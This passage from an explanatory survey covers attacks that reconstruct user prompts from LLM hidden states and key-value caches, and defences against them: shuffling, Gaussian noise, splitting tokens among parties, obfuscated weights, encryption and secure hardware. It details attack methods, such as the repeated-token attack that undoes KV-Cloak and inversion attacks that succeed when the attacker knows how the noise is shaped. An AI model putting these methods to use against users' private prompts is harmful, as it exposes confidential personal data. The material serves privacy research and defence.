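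STIP and Centaur hide the embedding table from the server, but the server may still be able to run candidates. Many models use the same table, transposed, to score the next token, and the server has that copy. A server could also collect embeddings from repeated requests until it had them for most of the vocabulary.

Both schemes also relied on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two quantities are related. The theorem implies that, on average, a shuffled random projection of a vector is less correlated with the original than a single number computed from that vector. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number can be enough to identify a candidate if no other candidate produces the same number. The theorem also treats each token's vector separately, while the attack depends on how attention links the tokens.

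*PermLLM* (2024) listed its scheme's non-standard security assumption as the main limitation. Accepting that assumption allowed the scheme to generate a token every three seconds with a six-billion-parameter model, far faster than fully encrypted methods.

### Shuffling with a little noise

Thomas and colleagues then tried to stop their attack on Gemma-2-2B by adding random noise to the input embeddings, putting a random vector in front of the prompt, or storing the model's weights in fewer bits. The table gives the ROUGE-L of the reconstructions at the most vulnerable layer, and the altered model's score on LiveBench, a general test of ability, as a share of the original model's score.

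| Change | Not shuffled | Entries and positions shuffled | LiveBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector in front | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Neither shuffling nor noise of 0.01 stopped the attack alone, but together they did, without visibly harming the model. One reason may be that sorting can bring two vectors closer together but never further apart, so the margin shrinks and less noise causes mistakes. Shuffling only the positions also lowered the score to 0.07, perhaps because a wrong match can use up a state that belongs to another token.

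This row is the most promising in the table, but the attack had not been redesigned to cope with noise. Thomas and colleagues say that resisting the attack is necessary but not sufficient for security.

KV-Cloak, the defence that scrambles key-value caches in blocks, failed in November 2026. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that uses a text made of one repeated token. A block of 16 different items has about 21 trillion possible orders, but if the items are nearly all the same, most of those orders look identical. This leaves as few as 16 possibilities, which is few enough for the attack to work out how to undo the scheme's secret matrices. In all eleven models tested, the attack recovered every token of the protected text, but not their order. Reconstructions of the text had a similarity of 0.947 to the original, and the attack's first guess at a sensitive value was right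 97.5% of the time.

### Giving each party only some of the tokens

SipIt and the attack by Thomas and colleagues both need an unbroken run of states from the first position. *Cascade* (2025), also by Thomas and colleagues, proposes splitting this run among several parties. Attention is the only part of a transformer that combines positions, so each party can handle a few tokens and compute everything except attention on its own. Other machines compute attention between pairs of token groups and return partial results, which the parties combine into the exact output of the ordinary model.

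A party that holds only the states at positions 3, 5 and 10 has to guess the first three tokens together, then the next two, and then the last five. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the last step alone has about 10²⁷ possibilities. The amount of computation depends on the longest gap, so the scheme spreads out each party's tokens.

The figure of 10²⁷ assumes that every token is equally likely, which overstates the difficulty for ordinary text. If 100 candidates per token were enough, as they were on average in the attack on unshuffled states, a gap of five would leave only 10¹⁰ combinations. Thomas and colleagues favour much safer settings. With eight parties holding runs of eight tokens, the next state a party can check is 57 tokens further on, which makes a search infeasible even with only 100 candidates per token.

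A trained model can also try to fill the gaps without searching. Thomas and colleagues found that, with eight parties, the model's reconstructions had a ROUGE-L of 0.47 when each party held single tokens and 0.22 when each held runs of eight.

Longer runs reveal more consecutive text to each party, though, because a party starts from the embeddings of its own tokens and can read them directly. "Maria Keller, 47" would fit in a run of eight tokens, and two parties could hold the clinic's whole sentence between them. The scheme also assumes that the parties follow the rules and don't pool what they see.

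Cascade is faster than encryption. Running 128 tokens through BERT-Large took 0.27 seconds normally, 1.58 seconds with the eight-party version of Cascade on 18 machines, and 74 seconds with Puma, an encrypted scheme. Cascade also sent less data between machines, 0.2 gigabytes compared with Puma's 27. But unlike Puma, Cascade has no proof of security. The only evidence Thomas and colleagues give is that the attacks they tried did badly.

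### No middle ground for Gaussian noise

Cascade needs several machines that don't cooperate against the user. Adding noise would be easier for a service that only wants to store hidden states. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, made the most systematic search for noise that protects the prompt and keeps the model useful. Bell used only Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, but varied how it was divided among the entries of the state.

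In the main search, Bell released one last-token state per prompt and measured two things:

- Utility is how often the model's most likely next token stays the same after the noise.
- Privacy is how well the prompt resists a matching test. The attacker compares the noisy state with those of about 50,000 candidate prompts, including the right one, and succeeds if the right one comes out closest.

Bell called a result moderate in both utility and privacy if the model kept its top prediction at least half the time and the best attacker succeeded at most half the time. None of the 1,536 Gaussian designs tested across 32 layers of five models met both conditions, even when Bell lowered the utility requirement to 20%. At 10%, only three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 small.

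The matching test is easier for the attacker than recovering an unknown prompt, because the right answer is on the list. A design that fails the test might still protect an unusual sentence that no attacker would think to list, but it gives little protection to a form letter in which only the name is unknown.

### Why noise has to leave something visible

Bell also proves that every Gaussian design has a weakness. The proof is easiest to follow when the noise in each entry is independent. Let Fᵢ be the sensitivity of the model's prediction to entry i, so that moving the entry by a small amount δ changes the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½Fᵢδ². Noise with variance sᵢ then costs about ½Fᵢsᵢ on average, and a limit K on the total cost means that

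½ (F₁s₁ + F₂s₂ + … + F_d s_d) ≤ K.

The sum has d terms, so at least one of them satisfies Fᵢsᵢ ≤ 2K/d. Now take two states that differ only in that entry, by an amount δ with Fᵢδ² = ρ². Their squared distance, measured against the noise, is

δ² / sᵢ = ρ² / (Fᵢsᵢ) ≥ ρ²d / (2K).

If noise degrades the predictions by a fixed amount, hidden states with more entries are easier to tell apart along some direction. Bell proves the same bound for noise correlated between entries.

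For example, if a state has 4,096 entries and the limit K is 1 nat (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), a noisy model at that limit assigns probabilities about 2.7 times too low, on average, to the tokens the original would choose. If ρ² is 0.01, the predictions from the two states differ by only about 0.005 nats. But the squared distance between the states is at least 20.5, so they are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. An attacker choosing between them would be right about 99% of the time.

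The bound applies to the worst pair of states, which real prompts may never produce. It rules out a guarantee for every possible pair, but Bell acknowledges that it can't by itself explain why all 1,536 designs in the search failed on real prompts.

### The design that seemed 13 times better

One of Bell's designs looked very successful at first. It added noise along 128 directions in which different prompts' states were far apart but changes had little effect on the model's prediction. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who picked the closest of 500 candidates by ordinary distance succeeded only 7% of the time. Against other designs that harmed the predictions equally, the attacker succeeded 93% to 95% of the time.

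Then Bell gave the attacker a description of the noise, though not its actual values. The success rate rose to 100% at every noise level.

Suppose a defender wants to hide which of two made-up states, (1.00, 5) and (1.01, −5), a model produced. The model uses only the first entry, so the defender adds noise of around 50 to the second. An attacker who compares states by ordinary distance can then only guess, because almost all of that distance is noise. But an attacker who knows where the noise is can ignore the second entry and tell the states apart by the first, which is still exactly 1.00 or 1.01.

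The design was impractical even before it failed. Reaching the 7% degraded the model's predictions by about 7 nats, which means the noisy model gave the original model's outputs probabilities more than 1,100 times too low on average.

The noise has to reach every direction to defeat an attacker who knows the design. The design suggested by the bound gives each entry noise with a variance inversely proportional to that entry's sensitivity, so that every entry adds the same amount to the bound. At σ = 5, this was the only design that kept the attacker's success at or below 0.1% in all 32 layers.

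Bell also tested it against a stronger attacker, who saw the states at every position of a 32-token text in GPT-2 small. To invert these states, the attacker trained a neural network on states with the same type of noise.

| Noise added | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every entry, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Inversely proportional to sensitivity, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

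The last row's apparent success against inversion can't be compared fairly with the row above, because σ = 5 means very different things in the two rows. Bell's rule for the final design, K = σ²d/2, puts the damage to GPT-2 small at 9,600 nats. A similar estimate for equal noise is only about 2.5 nats, judging by the sensitivities in a similar-sized model that Bell trained. To limit the final design's damage to 1 nat, σ would have to be about 0.05, a hundredth of the tested value.

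The model's predictions at this setting are almost certainly useless, although 9,600 isn't a realistic measurement because the estimate holds only for small noise. The main search supports this, since none of its designs kept even 20% of the top predictions while holding the attacker to 50%.

### How much of the state does prediction need?

The made-up states had one entry for prediction and another that mostly identified the prompt. Bell found signs of a similar division in larger models. In Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models, 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the measured sensitivity of the predictions, compared with only 53% to 58% in GPT-2 models.

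Most of what separates prompts lies outside those directions. They contain a share of the distance between neighbouring states of roughly

√(k/d),

where k is the number of directions. For 128 of 4,096, that is about 18%. Any 128 directions chosen at random would contain about as much, so the sensitive directions don't seem to avoid the differences between prompts. This helps explain why noise fails. A defender can bury the other directions in noise, but the model needs these 128 kept fairly accurate, and 18% of the distance may be plenty for an attacker who knows where to look.

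The 99% figure is less reliable than it appears. Bell measured sensitivity in these three models with only 200 examples, which can reveal at most 200 directions, so the top 128 were bound to account for most of the measured sensitivity. When Bell split the examples in half, the two halves also gave different directions.

The model's predictions react strongly to small changes along the 128 directions, but they evidently depend on other parts of the state as well. In a further test on Mistral-7B, removing those directions from a middle-layer state changed the predictions by only 0.06 nats, whereas keeping only those directions changed them by several nats.

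### A model with a separate memory

A new model could learn to keep the two kinds of information apart, even if an ordinary one doesn't. Bell trained a small model, the split-memory transformer, whose 768-entry hidden state is divided into a narrow trunk of 64 or 128 entries and a wide memory containing the rest. The trunk feeds freely into the memory, but the memory affects the trunk only through a gate that starts almost closed. The model predicts the next token from the trunk alone, so a defender can add much more noise to the memory.

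To compare models, Bell calculated how much the best-shaped noise should improve on equal noise in every direction. The predicted improvement was a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 in an ordinary model of the same size and 21 to 33 in the version with a 64-entry trunk. Existing pretrained models reached at most 9.3. The split-memory model was also the only one to reach the region that all 1,536 noise designs had missed.

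But it was much worse at predicting text, with an average loss of 6.08 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for the ordinary model. This means it gave the correct next token a probability about 6.4 times lower on average. In a series of models from 30 million to a billion parameters, this gap grew from 1.18 to 2.15 nats. Results also varied between training runs, with ratios of 10, 16 and 32 from the same design. A model only has to keep its own predictions to land in the missing region, and these predictions were already poor.

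Bell trained all these models on the same limited amount of text, so longer training might reduce the penalty. The proof covers only Gaussian noise, not other kinds of alteration such as rounding or dropout. Bell did try another kind, a small network trained to discard identifying information, but it failed in all 44 tests.

### Training the user's part of the model to hide the text

Bell's attackers knew the model's weights. If the user runs some of the layers, as in a model split between a phone and a server, the user can retrain those layers and keep the new weights secret. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) studied a split where the user runs the first four and last four layers and the server runs the rest. The server's operator follows the protocol but tries to read the user's prompts and the model's answers. The operator has the original public weights of every layer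 and the retrained weights of the server's layers.

Without a defence, the server could rebuild most of both. Across three models and three collections of questions, its reconstructions had average BLEU scores of 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

The defence, called ADMI, first trains the user's layers away from the public weights, so that the server's copies no longer match. It then passes the outgoing states through a small network that adds noise and learns to keep only the information needed for the task. Another small network on the user's side retains details from the original states and restores some of them when the server returns its result.

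With ADMI, the reconstructions scored below 0.08 in eight of the nine tests. In the ninth, which used Qwen2.5-7B on a general collection of instructions, the server's reconstructions of the answers scored 0.49. A simpler attack, which ran the server's output through the public version of the last four layers, scored 0.76 on the same test.

The effect on answer quality varied. On financial questions, the quality score fell by 2% to 8%. On the general instructions, it fell by 30% for one model and rose by 16% for another. Text generation was 18% slower on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% slower on Llama-3-8B. The user also has to take part in training, and the protection depends on keeping the user's layers secret. Gu and colleagues didn't test it against a server that had collected matching pairs of private text and states.

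A more modest goal is to hide a text's details but not its gist. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), small added networks alter the states so that an attacker can tell that a text is an airline review but can't recover the flight or date. The networks increased response time by 5.6% to 8.4%. Hiding only the details might be enough for a customer complaint, but it would not protect a patient who wants to keep their diagnosis secret.

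### Disguising the model along with the text

Adding noise only to the data leaves the model to work with damaged input. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, also change the model to match the altered data. The user takes a public model and secretly renumbers its vocabulary, so that the number for "Maria" might now stand for "harbour". The user then rearranges the model's tables to match, transforms the other weights with secret matrices and some noise, and sends the altered model to the server.

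To use it, the user sends the renumbered prompt. The server runs its copy of the model as usual and returns an answer that looks like gibberish until the user reverses the numbering.

A renumbered vocabulary on its own is a simple substitution cipher, and someone who sees enough text can start to break it by counting which tokens are most common. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that whoever runs the server knows the method, has the altered model and counts tokens over time. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the altered model ran about as fast as the ordinary one.

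These figures are much better than noise alone has produced, but the user needs the original weights to make the disguised copy, so the method can't protect prompts sent to a model that a company keeps secret. Each user with their own secret numbering also needs a separate copy on the server, which is expensive for a model of this size. Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much the method leaks, but the 5% figure comes from tests with known attacks, and KV-Cloak also looked secure until someone designed an attack for it.

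### Encrypted computation

Encrypted methods offer a stronger guarantee. With fully homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, and the server computes an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The server therefore has no readable hidden state to invert unless it can break the encryption.

Secure multi-party computation divides each number between parties instead. To hide the number 5, a user could give 12 to one party and −7 to another. Each party can double its share without knowing the other's, and the results, 24 and −14, add up to 10. But if each party replaces a negative share with zero, the results are 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 5. Non-linear steps like this one therefore require long exchanges between the parties, and every transformer layer has many such steps. The number stays hidden only if the parties don't combine their shares.

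Both methods are still far too slow for a chatbot. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports that fully homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation. Lin and colleagues report that BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with shared computation, takes about 8 minutes per token on LLaMA-7B. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take more than a day.

Luo and colleagues cite another method that takes 14 minutes per token, which they describe as about 840 times slower than normal. That figure assumes a normal speed of one token per second. Gu and colleagues measured about 25 tokens per second on a model of similar size, and compared with that speed the method would be about 21,000 times slower.

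### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is the only one of these methods that protects the hidden states without altering them or drastically slowing the model. In confidential computing, the processor runs the model in a protected area and encrypts data that passes in and out. The model's predictions don't change because its hidden states are unaltered. Lin and colleagues cite PipeLLM, a system that slows models with 13 to 175 billion parameters by less than 20%.

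This protection requires recent processors, and many data centres still run older ones. An add-on circuit board can protect some older machines, but Lin and colleagues consider refitting them very expensive. Another approach runs the sensitive steps on a protected main processor and the rest on an ordinary graphics processor, but the constant transfers between them interfere with key-value caches and other techniques that make large services fast.

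The guarantee also holds only if the hardware has no flaws and all sensitive data either stays inside the protected area or is encrypted before it leaves. Keeping an unencrypted key-value cache outside that area violates the second condition.
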